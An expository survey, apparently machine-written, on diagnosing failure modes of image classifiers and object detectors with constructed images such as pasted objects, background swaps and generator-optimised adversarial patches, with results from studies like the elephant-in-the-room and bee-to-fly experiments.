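# Using Constructed Images to Diagnose Failures of Vision Models

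## What it means to diagnose a vision model with constructed images

A constructed image is a test image that a researcher has composed from other images, or made or edited with an image generator. Researchers run such images through a vision model, a program that takes in a picture and outputs a description of its contents, to find errors that ordinary test photographs leave hidden. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, give a small example. They ran a photograph of a bee through ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, and the network labelled it "bee" with 55% confidence. They then pasted a traffic light into the photograph and left the rest alone. The output became "fly", with 97% confidence. (A search against the network, which had turned up coloured circles as a feature that pushes bees towards "fly", led them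 to try a traffic light.)

On its own this is an error on one image, and it could be a quirk of that photograph. A failure mode is a kind of error that recurs across many images and that a person can describe in words, for instance "this network takes bees near traffic lights for flies". To show that the failure mode exists, one needs many bees, with and without traffic lights. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), a paper on auditing medical image classifiers, puts the condition as a formula:

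$$e(S_{y,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}})$$

Here $S_{y,\text{attr}}$ is the set of images of class $y$ that have some attribute, $S_{y,\neg\text{attr}}$ is the set of images of the same class that lack it, and $e$ is the error rate. The formula does not specify how large the gap must be or how finely to describe the attribute. *CB-SLICE* (2026) raises the second problem with a classifier that does badly on blond men. That group may contain smaller groups, such as young men or men with rosy cheeks, each with its own failure mode, and a single broad description would hide them.

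A benchmark score is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of test images, or some similar average. It can stay high while a failure mode goes unnoticed. The standard test set for ResNet50 holds 50,000 photographs, fifty for each class. If the network got every one of the fifty bees wrong, its score would fall by a tenth of a percentage point, and if none of the fifty bees sits near a traffic light, the failure mode in question would not touch the score at all. One can sort the errors on a fixed test set into groups, and a good deal of recent work does so, but *FailureAtlas* (2025) points out that such methods can find only what the dataset happens to contain and have trouble isolating the factor that causes the error. (The paper itself tests programs that draw pictures from text, where an experimenter can write whatever prompt the test needs.)

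Constructing the image helps with both difficulties, because the experimenter can make the rare combination by changing one thing. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, defines a counterfactual as an input that differs from the original in a few meaningful respects while everything else stays fixed. The thesis relates this to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing that two things go together, $P(Y \mid X)$, and finding out what happens when someone brings one of them about, $P(Y \mid do(X))$. Suppose a model makes more errors on found photographs of bees near traffic lights. Those photographs may also be blurrier or taken from further away. If the model changes its label for a bee photograph after the experimenter pastes in a traffic light, blur and distance can't explain the change, although pasting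 introduces other possible causes, such as a hard edge around the pasted object.

### What classifiers and detectors output

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, out of a fixed list. Internally it computes a number $l_k$ for each class $k$ and turns these numbers into values that sum to one, by a formula called softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(l_k)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j)}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest $p_k$, and the confidence is that largest value (*Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, 2025). Because the $p_k$ values must sum to one, this kind of classifier cannot label an image "none of these" or "a bee and a traffic light".

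A confidence of 97% means a 97% chance of being right only if the model is well calibrated. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the answers given at 0.9 confidence are correct. *h-calibration* (2025) notes that popular modern networks tend to be more overconfident than older, shallower models, despite being more accurate. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports that vision transformers, a newer family of networks, are better calibrated than convolutional networks such as ResNet50. The 97% in the bee case is therefore weak evidence on its own. The change in the same network's output between two nearly identical images is more informative.

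An object detector has a harder job than a classifier because it must also locate each object. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, write its output as triples $\langle b, s, c \rangle$, where $b$ gives the coordinates of a box around the object, $s$ is a score and $c$ is a category. Users normally discard detections below some score, which is 0.5 in most of that paper's illustrations. A detector can therefore fail in ways a classifier cannot. It may miss an object, put the box in the wrong place, or change its output for a chair because something has appeared on the other side of the room. For this reason, *GH-ESD* (2025) argues for studying a detector's failure modes at the level of single objects and their surroundings, not whole images.

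Two datasets supply most of the photographs and most of the training data. One is ImageNet, which dates from 2009. Its commonly used subset, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools and places. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), its makers collected pictures from the web under headings from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. They then paid online workers to confirm that each picture contained the named object, without showing them alternative labels. There are over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Because the test labels are not public, researchers usually report results on the validation set. Many pictures in the class "tiger cat" show actual tigers, and Kisel and colleagues estimate that between 15% and 21% of validation images contain objects from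 more than one class, though each image has only one official label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest in classification and detection that made the dataset a common benchmark.

COCO, short for Common Objects in Context, is the usual dataset for detectors. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 images of everyday scenes with 2.5 million labelled objects of 91 types. They tried to avoid pictures of a single centred object, and their images contain 7.7 labelled objects on average, compared with 3.0 for ImageNet. Workers also traced the outline of every object. The outlines were meant for measuring how precisely a model locates objects, but they also make COCO convenient for constructing images, such as by cutting an elephant out of one photograph and pasting it into another.

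### Noise and nameable features

The best-known way to make a vision model fail does not involve anything a person would call an object. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified image $x$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ to its pixels that would make a classifier $f$ output a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

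The last condition only keeps the result a valid image of $m$ pixel values. They called the results adversarial examples. In their demonstration, AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labeled all the altered photographs "ostrich", though to a person they looked the same as the originals. The damage depends more on how the change is chosen than on its size. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time under random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable, but a far smaller change computed against that classifier reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

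This was an important discovery, and it shows that networks have blind spots, but it is poor material for diagnosis because the change $r$ looks like static, which gives a person no hypothesis to test. Casper and colleagues compare two patches meant to make a network label bees as flies. The patch optimised pixel by pixel shows fine-grained texture and no coherent objects, whereas the patch made with an image generator shows coloured circles. A person can form a guess from the circles and test it, for example with a traffic light.

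An error can recur across many images and still not be a failure mode as defined above. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single, barely visible pattern to almost any photograph makes a network misclassify it with high probability. This is not a failure mode because nobody can say in words what the pattern depicts. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, however. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the pixel changes that several networks yield for the same image and found shapes that people could recognise, including a frog. But averaging brings out what the networks have in common, so it is of limited use for finding out what is wrong with one of them.

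### Generators, latent spaces and inversion

Most methods use an image generator to produce features that people can name. A generator is a network $g$ that takes a list of numbers $z$, the latent code, and outputs an image $g(z)$. The space of all codes is the latent space. It is useful because a small step in it tends to change something meaningful, such as hair colour or the shape of an object, whereas a small step in pixel space gives only noise. Some attacks keep the code fixed and change the numbers that pass between the generator's inner layers, which also count as latent values.

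Many of the founding experiments used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained together. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. Both improve through this competition until the generated images are hard to distinguish from real ones. A conditional GAN also takes a class label, so an experimenter can request a "7" or a "bee". Several newer attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps. A text prompt often guides this process, which lets an experimenter request a change in plain words.

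*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) describes how to search a generator's latent space for images that a classifier gets wrong. The search fixes a source class, which the image should actually show, and a target class, which the classifier should wrongly output. It starts from a random latent code $z$ and adjusts it to lower the sum of three terms. The main term, $-\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$, shrinks as the classifier $f$ grows more confident that the image made by the generator $g$ belongs to the target class. The second keeps $z$ near its starting point, because otherwise every search might end at the same image. The third uses another classifier to keep the image recognisable as the source class. *Defuse* (2021) extended this approach towards diagnosis by mapping where misclassified images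 lie in latent space and finding regions where they cluster.

To edit a particular photograph $x$ rather than generate a new image, one must first find the code $z$ for which $g(z)$ is closest to $x$. This step is called inversion. The match is seldom exact, and a background or an unusual face may come back subtly different. A classifier may then misclassify the edited image because of the reconstruction rather than the edit, so a careful test also runs the classifier on the unedited reconstruction. Edits can also be entangled, meaning that a step meant to change one attribute changes others too. Adversarial pivotal tuning inverts a photograph and then adjusts the generator's weights until the output fools a classifier while staying close to the original.

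### When an attack succeeds

A picture of a bee still shows a bee after a tiny pixel change, but a generated or heavily edited image may not show what it was meant to. A person has to check it, because the model's label may be correct even when it differs from the intended one. Song and colleagues therefore define a successful attack as one where $o(x) \neq f(x)$, where $o(x)$ is the label a person would give and $f(x)$ is the classifier's label. Casper and colleagues use the same rule.

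The rule changes how many errors count against a model. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each handwritten digit against each of two classifiers that came with mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes. By construction, the classifiers got every image wrong. The team then showed each image to five online workers, who could also answer that it was no digit at all. The majority saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for one classifier and 88.8% for the other, but for the digit 1 the figures were 48.3% and 57.3%. Without the human check, the attack's success rate would have appeared to be 100%, even though about half of the apparent errors on the digit 1 were the generator's.

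Later authors have added conditions. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) requires that people give the altered image the same label as the original (the change is then class-preserving), that the model disagree with them, and that people not notice the alteration. The last condition matters to someone trying to get an image past a human reviewer, but it is unnecessary for diagnosis, since a traffic light in plain view is as good a test as a hidden one. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) did not require it, and accepted any image with a recognisable class, realistic or not.

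Fazlija and colleagues also exclude photographs that the model originally misclassified and images with more than one correct label. The second exclusion complicates the use of pasted composites. "Traffic light" is an ImageNet class, so the bee photograph has two defensible labels after the paste, and a network that output "traffic light" would have made no mistake worth reporting. The example still shows a failure because the network output "fly", which is neither of those labels.

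### Two ways to order the methods

Some methods insert a region into an image and leave the rest unchanged, while others pass the whole image through a generator, which may change any pixel. The change may be random, chosen by a person, optimised against the model under test, or set by a design fixed before anyone sees the model's answers.

| What decides the change | Inserted region | Whole image |
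|---|---|---|
| Chance | Object transplanting | – |
| A person | Copy/paste attacks | Edits by text prompt |
| Optimisation against the model | Semantic-feature patches | Latent-space search; adversarial pivotal tuning |
| A prespecified design | Pasted faces | Edited facial attributes |

The column matters mostly because the way an image was made affects what else might have caused an error. Inserting a region leaves a visible seam and an odd combination of objects. A regenerated image looks more natural, but other parts of it may have changed unintentionally.

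How the images are chosen affects what one can conclude. Rosenfeld and colleagues picked objects and scenes at random, without optimisation, and moved each object across the scene step by step. Errors that turn up in such a scan must be fairly common among images of that kind, and one can count them. Optimisation can find failures too rare for random sampling to be likely to find, but it shows only that a failure exists, not how common it is. A prespecified design can test whether one attribute, such as apparent age, changes the output when the rest is held constant, but only for attributes that somebody thought of beforehand.

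Some methods fit more than one category. Casper and colleagues also tried a "region" attack, which overwrites a small block of the generator's internal values before the remaining layers produce the image, so a local change in latent space may not stay local in the image. The bee and the traffic light belong in two rows because optimisation produced the coloured circles, which then reminded a person of a traffic light.

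## Pasting objects into scenes to test detectors

Object transplanting means cutting an object out of one image along its outline and placing it in another scene. Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced the term in 2018, in a study of five object detectors trained on COCO. They drew two COCO images at random and chose a random object from one, skipping objects that were too large to move much or too small to have distinguishing features. Copy/paste attacks differ in that people choose the object for the wrong label it might provoke. The team copied the pixels inside the object's outline into the other image and left the remaining pixels unchanged. They then moved the object in steps of ten pixels through every position where it fitted entirely inside the picture, which gives about a thousand test images for a typical photograph. They ran the detector on each one and compared the results with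 its output for the untouched scene.

The paper's title refers to an elephant pasted into a living room. The detector was Faster R-CNN with a NASNet backbone, the most accurate of the five. At several positions it did not detect the elephant, although nothing stood in front of it, and at one position it labelled the elephant "chair". It also stopped detecting a cup and a book at some positions, and changed a chair's label to "couch". These changes to other objects are the most surprising effect, because the paper reports them even for objects that the elephant does not overlap. In another scene, with a keyboard pasted among hot dogs, the same detector labelled one hot dog "teddy bear".

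### Counting the changed positions

The published pictures are not typical cases, since Rosenfeld and colleagues ranked their results for display by how many new categories appeared in them. To find out how common the changes are, they took 29 images, moved an object across each in steps of five pixels, and gave each position $(x, y)$ a matching score:

$$S = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}{\max(n_{\text{before}},\ n_{\text{after}} - 1)}$$

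Here $n_{\text{before}}$ is the number of detections in the original scene, and $n_{\text{after}}$ is the number after the paste. The team paired boxes of the same class across the two sets so that the total overlap was as large as possible, which gave $k$ pairs. Each $w$ is the overlap of one pair, from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for identical boxes. Dividing by the larger count makes both lost and extra boxes lower the score, and the "$-1$" accounts for the detection of the pasted object. If every original box survives unchanged, $S$ is 1.

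A position counts as affected when $S$ falls below a threshold $\tau$. If a scene has four detected objects and the paste makes one disappear without changing the other three boxes, the score is $3/4$, so the position does not count as affected at $\tau = 0.5$. The paper is inconsistent about this definition, however, because the caption of its results table describes $\tau$ as the minimum overlap at which two boxes match. Under that definition, the lost object would count at any threshold. The main text's definition makes the rates below conservative, because one lost object in a busy scene would often go uncounted.

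| Positions included | $\tau = 0.3$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.7$ | $\tau = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% |
| No original object covered by more than 20% | 3.1% | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% |
| No original object covered at all | 2.4% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% |

At a threshold of 0.5, pasting in the elephant changed the original detections at 20.6% of positions, but at only 4.5% of the positions where it covered nothing. If pasting has this 4.5% effect everywhere, covering accounts for about 16 of the 20.6 points, or nearly four fifths. This is a rough estimate because the elephant is also closest to other objects where it covers something, so the 16 points would include any disturbance that grows with closeness. Some of the changes are also correct, because a detector should stop reporting a cup that the elephant hides completely, but they still lower the score.

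The 4.5% is harder to excuse, because it means that at roughly one position in 22, an object that touched nothing else in the scene changed the detector's output for the rest of it. But the sample is only 29 images and the paper gives only averages over them, so a few scenes where the detector is easily disrupted could account for much of the 4.5%.

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, tested the same effect on a larger scale. They inserted objects where they overlapped no others, and counted an error whenever the detections of the other objects did not match those in the original image, so the test did not require correct labels. Across four commercial services and four publicly available models, 38,345 of 292,206 constructed images (about 13%) gave errors, with rates from 10.5% to 15.6% depending on the detector. These rates are not comparable with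 the 4.5%, because the procedure deliberately looked for positions likely to cause errors and kept exploring around those that did. But they do show that the effect was not limited to the 2018 sample. Wang and Su also chose objects that suited the scene and resized them to match others of their kind, so the errors do not require an object as out of place as an elephant. On manual inspection, all the failures were missed objects or detections of something that was not there, rather than changes of label.

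### Possible causes

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest four explanations. Covering part of an object hides evidence. Pasting leaves abrupt edges, which are rare in training photographs. The scene may combine objects that never appeared together in training, such as an elephant and a book. They favour the fourth explanation, which they call feature interference.

A detector such as Faster R-CNN first converts the image into a grid of numerical features, then labels each candidate box by pooling the features inside it. Because the box is a rectangle and the object usually is not, the pool includes features of anything else in the box. Each grid cell also depends on a wide area of the image, often wider than the box. An elephant beside a chair can therefore change the features that determine the chair's label without covering any of the chair. The authors think this influence from outside the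 object causes most of what they saw, and that the apparent effects of covering objects and of odd combinations are special cases of it.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also point to the networks' pooling layers, which can make the output change sharply when an object shifts slightly. This might explain why the elephant is detected in some positions but not others, but it doesn't seem to explain changes in the detection of distant objects, which don't move.

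Another suggested explanation is non-maximum suppression, a clean-up step. Detectors of this type propose many overlapping boxes, keep the one with the highest score, and delete others that overlap it heavily. If the elephant partly covers object A and the detector loses A, a box B that A had suppressed may now appear in the output. This can start a chain of changes from box to box that ends some distance from the elephant. But at the positions behind the 4.5% figure, the pasted object overlapped none of the original boxes, so neither covering nor a chain that starts with covering explains those cases well. The remaining possible explanations are edges, odd combinations and feature interference.

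To test whether unusual combinations of categories caused the errors, the team copied an object to another place in the same image, which adds no pair of categories that the photograph did not already contain. The errors persisted in the four randomly picked images they tried. The foot of a copied cow was labelled a "remote" near a television, and the bottom of a copied plant was labelled a handbag or a cup near a person's hand. Unseen pairs of categories are therefore not necessary for the errors. Context may still matter in another way, because a remote is a reasonable thing to expect next to a television. The copies also had cut edges and sometimes lay partly behind or in front of other things, so the test cannot separate the effects of context, edges and overlap from feature interference. The paper gives no error counts for this test.

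A second test bears more directly on interference. A different detector, YOLOv3, had labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". The label did not change when the team set every pixel outside the cat's box to zero. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog". The visible part of the cat was the same throughout, so missing evidence cannot fully explain "zebra". Blanking the surroundings also gave the cat a new hard outline, yet the detector labelled it correctly, which is evidence against edges as the cause here. The test used only one cat, and it does not show whether the harmful pixels caused the error because they formed an unfamiliar combination with the cat or simply because they were pooled with it.

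*Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (a 2018 study on COCO) removes context instead of adding it. For each category, it masks every instance in grey and measures how detection of the other categories changes. If two detectors depend on the same pairs of categories, the dependence probably comes from their shared dataset. Masking has the same weakness as pasting, however, because it changes the content of the image and also leaves traces of editing, in this case unusual grey shapes.

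### Background swaps with a matched control

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, found a way to keep most editing traces from affecting the comparison. They asked how much a classifier's label for an object depends on the background. From ImageNet they built a set with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and 450 test images for each. They cut out the foreground objects with an automatic segmentation program and pasted them onto new backgrounds in two ways. In Mixed-Same, the background comes from another image of the same class, so an insect might appear on a leaf from a different insect photograph. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from an image of a random class.

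Both versions contain pasted objects with rough edges and, sometimes, a fringe of the old background. The drop in accuracy from the first to the second therefore measures the effect of what the background shows, with the traces of pasting roughly cancelled. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs of these nine classes gave the following results:

- unedited photographs: 96.3%
- backgrounds from the same class: 89.9%
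- backgrounds from a random class: 75.6%

Accuracy was 20.7 points lower on random backgrounds than on unedited photographs, but 6.4 of those points were lost when the object was placed on any new background, even a suitable one. The remaining 14.3 points, about 580 of the 4,050 test images, are due to the background's class. Comparing only unedited photographs with random backgrounds would therefore overstate the effect of the background's class by almost half. Across the models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the gap between suitable and random backgrounds was 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet. More accurate models tended to have smaller gaps.

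They also trained a network on the random-background images, where the background gives no information about the label. It scored 71.3% on same-class backgrounds and 71.5% on random ones, so the gap disappeared even though the test images were the same. The random-background images are therefore unlikely to be simply harder to recognise. However, this network classified only 73.2% of unedited photographs correctly, compared with 86.0% for one trained on the originals.

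The cancellation is not perfect. A fringe of grass around a cut-out dog hardly shows on another lawn and shows clearly on the sea, so the editing traces may do more harm in the random version. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, dealt with this more thoroughly. They pasted ImageNet objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and graded each pairing by how far apart the two classes lie. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of weights $u_i$ for each class $i$, and the distance between two classes is

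$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

which they averaged, after rescaling, over ten classifiers. Every image in the comparison is a composite, as in the 2020 design, but the mismatch now increases by degrees. All 35 classifiers they tested lost accuracy as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 points from the closest pairings to the furthest. The set included vision transformers and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The decline remained after statistical controls for the object's size and position and for the particular object and background, and, in a separate sample of 30,000 composites, for the sharpness of the cut edge. It did depend on the measure of distance. Distances taken from WordNet or from text produced differently shaped curves.

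The same study partly tests for feature interference in vision transformers, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches and then gathers information from them into a final answer. One such network sometimes answered wrongly even though many patches individually indicated the right object. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was still among its five highest-ranked answers. This looks like the mixing that Rosenfeld and colleagues described, in which the surroundings outweigh the evidence for the object. However, most of the lost accuracy came from images where few patches indicated the object, and Bersch and colleagues say they have not established what causes the errors where many patches did.

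The 2018 experiment had no matched control of this sort. Researchers could add one by pasting at each position either an object that belongs in the scene or a sham edit, such as a piece of blank wall cut to the elephant's outline. If the blank piece disrupted detection of distant objects as often as the elephant does, the edges would be the cause.

### Newer detectors and vision-language models

The 2018 detectors were convolutional networks. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five more recent or still widely used detectors on edited COCO images, including three transformers (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE). One set of edits moved, resized or rotated an object within its own photograph and filled the hole it left. Average precision, a standard accuracy score that falls with both missed and false detections, stayed at about 94% of its original level when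 the object was moved but fell to 57% when it was rotated. These figures cover only the edited object, not its neighbours.

Giving the object a new natural background harmed detection more. The number of missed objects rose by 90% for Deformable DETR and by 227% for Faster R-CNN, with the other three detectors in between, while false detections fell for all five. So the detectors usually failed by missing the object, the first of the three effects in the elephant picture. Lower confidence does not seem to be the main reason for the misses. On the least compatible backgrounds, the share of objects for which the detector proposed any roughly correct box fell by 22.5%, whereas confidence in the boxes it proposed fell by about 3%.

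Zlotnikov and colleagues checked in two ways whether pasting itself was responsible for the trends. First, they changed how the object was blended into its background, and the trends remained. Second, they sorted unedited COCO photographs by how well the object and scene go together. Average precision was 23% to 35% lower in the worst-matched fifth than in the middle fifth. Oddly, it was also 6% to 14% lower in the best-matched fifth than in the middle. Detection was therefore poorer in the most familiar settings as well as in unfamiliar ones, although unedited photographs also differ in ways that nobody controlled.

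To measure how well things go together, the study used normalised pointwise mutual information, which Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, apply to pairs of objects:

$$\text{NPMI}(c_i, c_j) = \frac{\log \frac{p(c_i, c_j)}{p(c_i)\,p(c_j)}}{-\log p(c_i, c_j)}$$

Here $p(c_i, c_j)$ is the share of images that contain both categories. The value is 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict, positive if more often, and negative if less. In COCO, toasters and microwaves score high and toasters and cars score low, while toasters and giraffes never appear together. On real COCO photographs, every type of model in the survey did better when an object appeared with objects it is typically found with. The gap was 5.4 points for the best of the Co-DINO detectors, 6.3 for Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text descriptions of what to find, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP,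 an open version of CLIP trained on about two billion image-text pairs. Different types of model are scored differently, so the gaps can be compared safely only within one type. OpenCLIP's gap was wider than that of CLIP, which was trained on a fifth as many pairs.

Photographs of objects in atypical combinations may be harder for other reasons, so Gairola and colleagues also rendered 5,523 scenes with an image generator, which leaves no cut edges. For a smaller Co-DINO detector, average precision fell from 90.8 with no accompanying objects to 85.5 with four typical ones, and from 87.9 to 77.3 with four atypical ones. Unfamiliar combinations therefore reduce accuracy somewhat even without pasting, but the size of the effect varies a great deal. Grounding DINO reached 92.4 on scenes containing only categories that never appear together in COCO, just below its 93.3 on typical scenes. That score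 may be inflated, because the same detector had helped filter out faulty scenes during construction.

There is less evidence on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that these models use both an object and its background to recognise it, and do best when both are intact. In the rendered scenes, the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision showed smaller gaps than most of the other models, and its gaps did not grow with the number of companions.

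These studies either change an object's surroundings and score that object, or render the whole scene afresh. None repeats the 2018 design of sliding a foreign object across a fixed scene and counting changes in the detection of objects already there, so there is no figure comparable to the 4.5% for a transformer detector or a vision-language model. Repeating the experiment on such models would show how often these changes occur and help explain why. Detectors of the DETR family output their final boxes without non-maximum suppression, so if their detections of distant objects still changed, non-maximum suppression could not be the cause.

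### How people do on the same kind of task

People might also find odd scenes hard, in which case a detector's errors would be weaker evidence of a fault in the detector. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test people, but they cite 1972 work by the psychologist Irving Biederman and note that people can recognise objects out of context, though more slowly. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) measured human performance on scenes from a simulated household in which objects floated, were the wrong size or appeared with objects they don't usually accompany. The study used people's answers as a benchmark for vision models and reports that a network designed to combine object and context reached human-level performance.

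Gairola and colleagues give the most direct comparison between people and a recent model. They asked people to name everything they could identify in 200 rendered scenes. Half showed an object alone, and half showed it among categories that never appear with it in COCO. People named the main object in 98.3% of the first group and 97.3% of the second. A classifier built on DINOv3, a large network trained on unlabelled images, and then tuned on COCO, scored 98.0% on the first group and 67.0% on the second. When its training included pasted objects, it scored 96.0% on the second group. People could therefore still recognise the main objects in the odd scenes, and most of the classifier's drop came from its training. Naming rates don't measure the extra time that Biederman's work suggests people need, and the comparison used a classifier and rendered scenes, so it doesn't show how people would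 do on the transplanted images of 2018.

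## Searching for semantic features that fool a classifier

Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted in objects chosen at random, whereas Casper and colleagues (2021; published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022) used optimisation to design what they inserted. Their semantic-feature attack adjusts values inside an image generator until the feature it produces makes a classifier output a chosen wrong label. A person then guesses what real object the feature resembles and tests the guess by pasting in a photograph of that object. The traffic light in the bee photograph came from this procedure.

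Casper and colleagues were partly inspired by the ringlet butterfly, whose eyespots stun its predators. The eyespots work on different predators and against different backgrounds, and a person can easily describe them. The researchers wanted attacks on classifiers to have both properties, because a feature that works under many conditions is better evidence about the classifier than one that works on a single photograph.

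### The objective

The generator was BigGAN, a GAN that draws pictures of ImageNet classes. The attack looks for a change $\delta$ to the values in BigGAN's inner layers that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\, L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\ y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is a source image, $t$ is a transformation such as a blur or a rotation, $l$ is the position of the feature, and $C$ is the classifier under attack. The procedure $A$ combines $x$, $t$, $l$ and $\delta$ into a test image. The first loss is the cross-entropy, which Song and colleagues also used. It equals minus the logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the target class $y_{\text{targ}}$, which is 4.6 when that confidence is 1% and 0.03 when it is 97%. The search follows gradients back through the classifier and the generator, so it needs access to the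 classifier's weights.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over random draws of the source image, the transformation and the position. The search changes only $\delta$ and must use the same $\delta$ for every draw. Suppose a pattern makes one bee photograph look like a fly to the classifier, but only when it sits exactly over the left wing. It lowers the loss for that photograph and position but hardly changes the average. A feature that works on most bees, across positions and colour shifts, lowers the average far more. Minimising the average therefore favours features that work across images. A diagnosis needs such features because a failure mode has to recur.

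The attack is universal if the source image $x$ can be any ImageNet photograph, and class-universal if every $x$ shows the same class, such as a bee. In the bee case, the search can find features that make the classifier output "fly" only when the image also shows a bee.

### Smoothness and disguise

The second loss, $L_{\text{reg}}$, affects what the feature looks like. In all versions it discourages fine-grained patterns by penalising total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ.

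A patch that produces the label "fly" by looking like a fly would teach nobody anything. Casper and colleagues call an attack disguised if its feature looks like something other than the target class. They aren't trying to deceive anyone with the disguise. They want a person to learn which other things might cause the error. Disguised attacks add three terms to the smoothness penalty:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1 V + \lambda_2 D + \lambda_3 H - \lambda_4 K$$

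The $\lambda$ values are weights, and $V$ is the total variation. The other three terms depend only on the feature, which the procedure cuts out of the image and resizes. $D$ comes from BigGAN's discriminator and shrinks as the feature looks more like a real photograph. $H$ is the entropy of the output of an auxiliary classifier $C'$. It is low when $C'$ puts nearly all its confidence in one class, so this term favours features that clearly look like some particular thing. $K$, the cross-entropy of $C'$ for the target class, is subtracted, so the total falls as $C'$ becomes less confident that the feature shows that class. No one specifies which other class the feature should look like, so this is determined by the search.

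For $C'$, the team used networks trained on attacked images (adversarial training) because these gave features that were easier to interpret. Casper and colleagues report that attacks succeed less often, take longer and need more screening when they must be universal, robust to transformations and disguised all at once.

### Patches, regions and generalised patches

In a patch attack, the generator produces a square picture, which the procedure pastes into a photograph. In the main experiments, the square covered 1/16 of the image, or a quarter of its width and height. The rest of the photograph is unchanged, as in object transplanting.

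A region attack starts from a generated image and replaces a square block of the generator's internal values at one fixed location. The resulting feature blends into its surroundings better than a pasted square, but it can also alter them. To limit these changes, the search penalises perceptual distance from the original image.

A generalised patch can have any shape. To make one, the procedure runs a region attack, compares the result with the original generated image pixel by pixel, and smooths the differences. It then cuts out the tenth of the pixels that changed most, which it can paste into any image. Region and generalised-patch attacks could change up to 1/8 of the latent values or the image. Patch attacks were generally the most successful of the three types, and the most detailed comparison used only patch attacks.

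### Tests on a ResNet50

Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the patch attack on a ResNet50. One was the full method, three left out one disguise term each, and one left out all three terms. Another left out the generator and optimised pixels directly. The last left out both the generator and the disguise terms, making it the ordinary pixel-level patch attack that Brown and colleagues published in 2017. For each version, they produced universal patches for randomly chosen target classes until they had 250 disguised ones, then pasted each into 100 source images and averaged the classifier's confidence in the target class.

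The ordinary pixel-level patches were the least effective of the seven versions, and only two versions produced disguised patches less often. The paper plots the results for each version but doesn't print averages. Results varied widely within each version, which the authors attribute largely to choosing targets at random, because some labels are much easier to provoke than others. Some versions were better than others at both fooling the network and staying disguised, while others were better at one but worse at the other.

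As a baseline, the team shrank ordinary photographs of the target class to the size of a patch and pasted them in. The classifier's mean confidence in the target class was 0.0024. Patches cropped from the centre of such photographs gave 0.0018. A classifier that spread its output evenly over 1,000 classes would give each one 0.001, so an ordinary picture of the target at this size hardly changes the output. The optimised patches therefore do not work merely because a small picture of the target is enough to produce its label, or merely because any pasted square with hard edges disrupts the classifier.

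The baseline doesn't rule out that an optimised patch contains a concentrated version of the target's own features. Casper and colleagues give the example of a patch that looks like a crane but has the target "pufferfish". At full size both they and the network see a crane, but its colouring and pattern also resemble a pufferfish's, and these may dominate when the patch is small. The 250 patches counted as disguised because the ResNet50 did not give them the target label when they filled the whole image, a criterion the crane patch also meets. A test with people would have been stricter, but Casper and colleagues used another network, Inception-v3, as a stand-in for human judgement of how realistic the patches looked.

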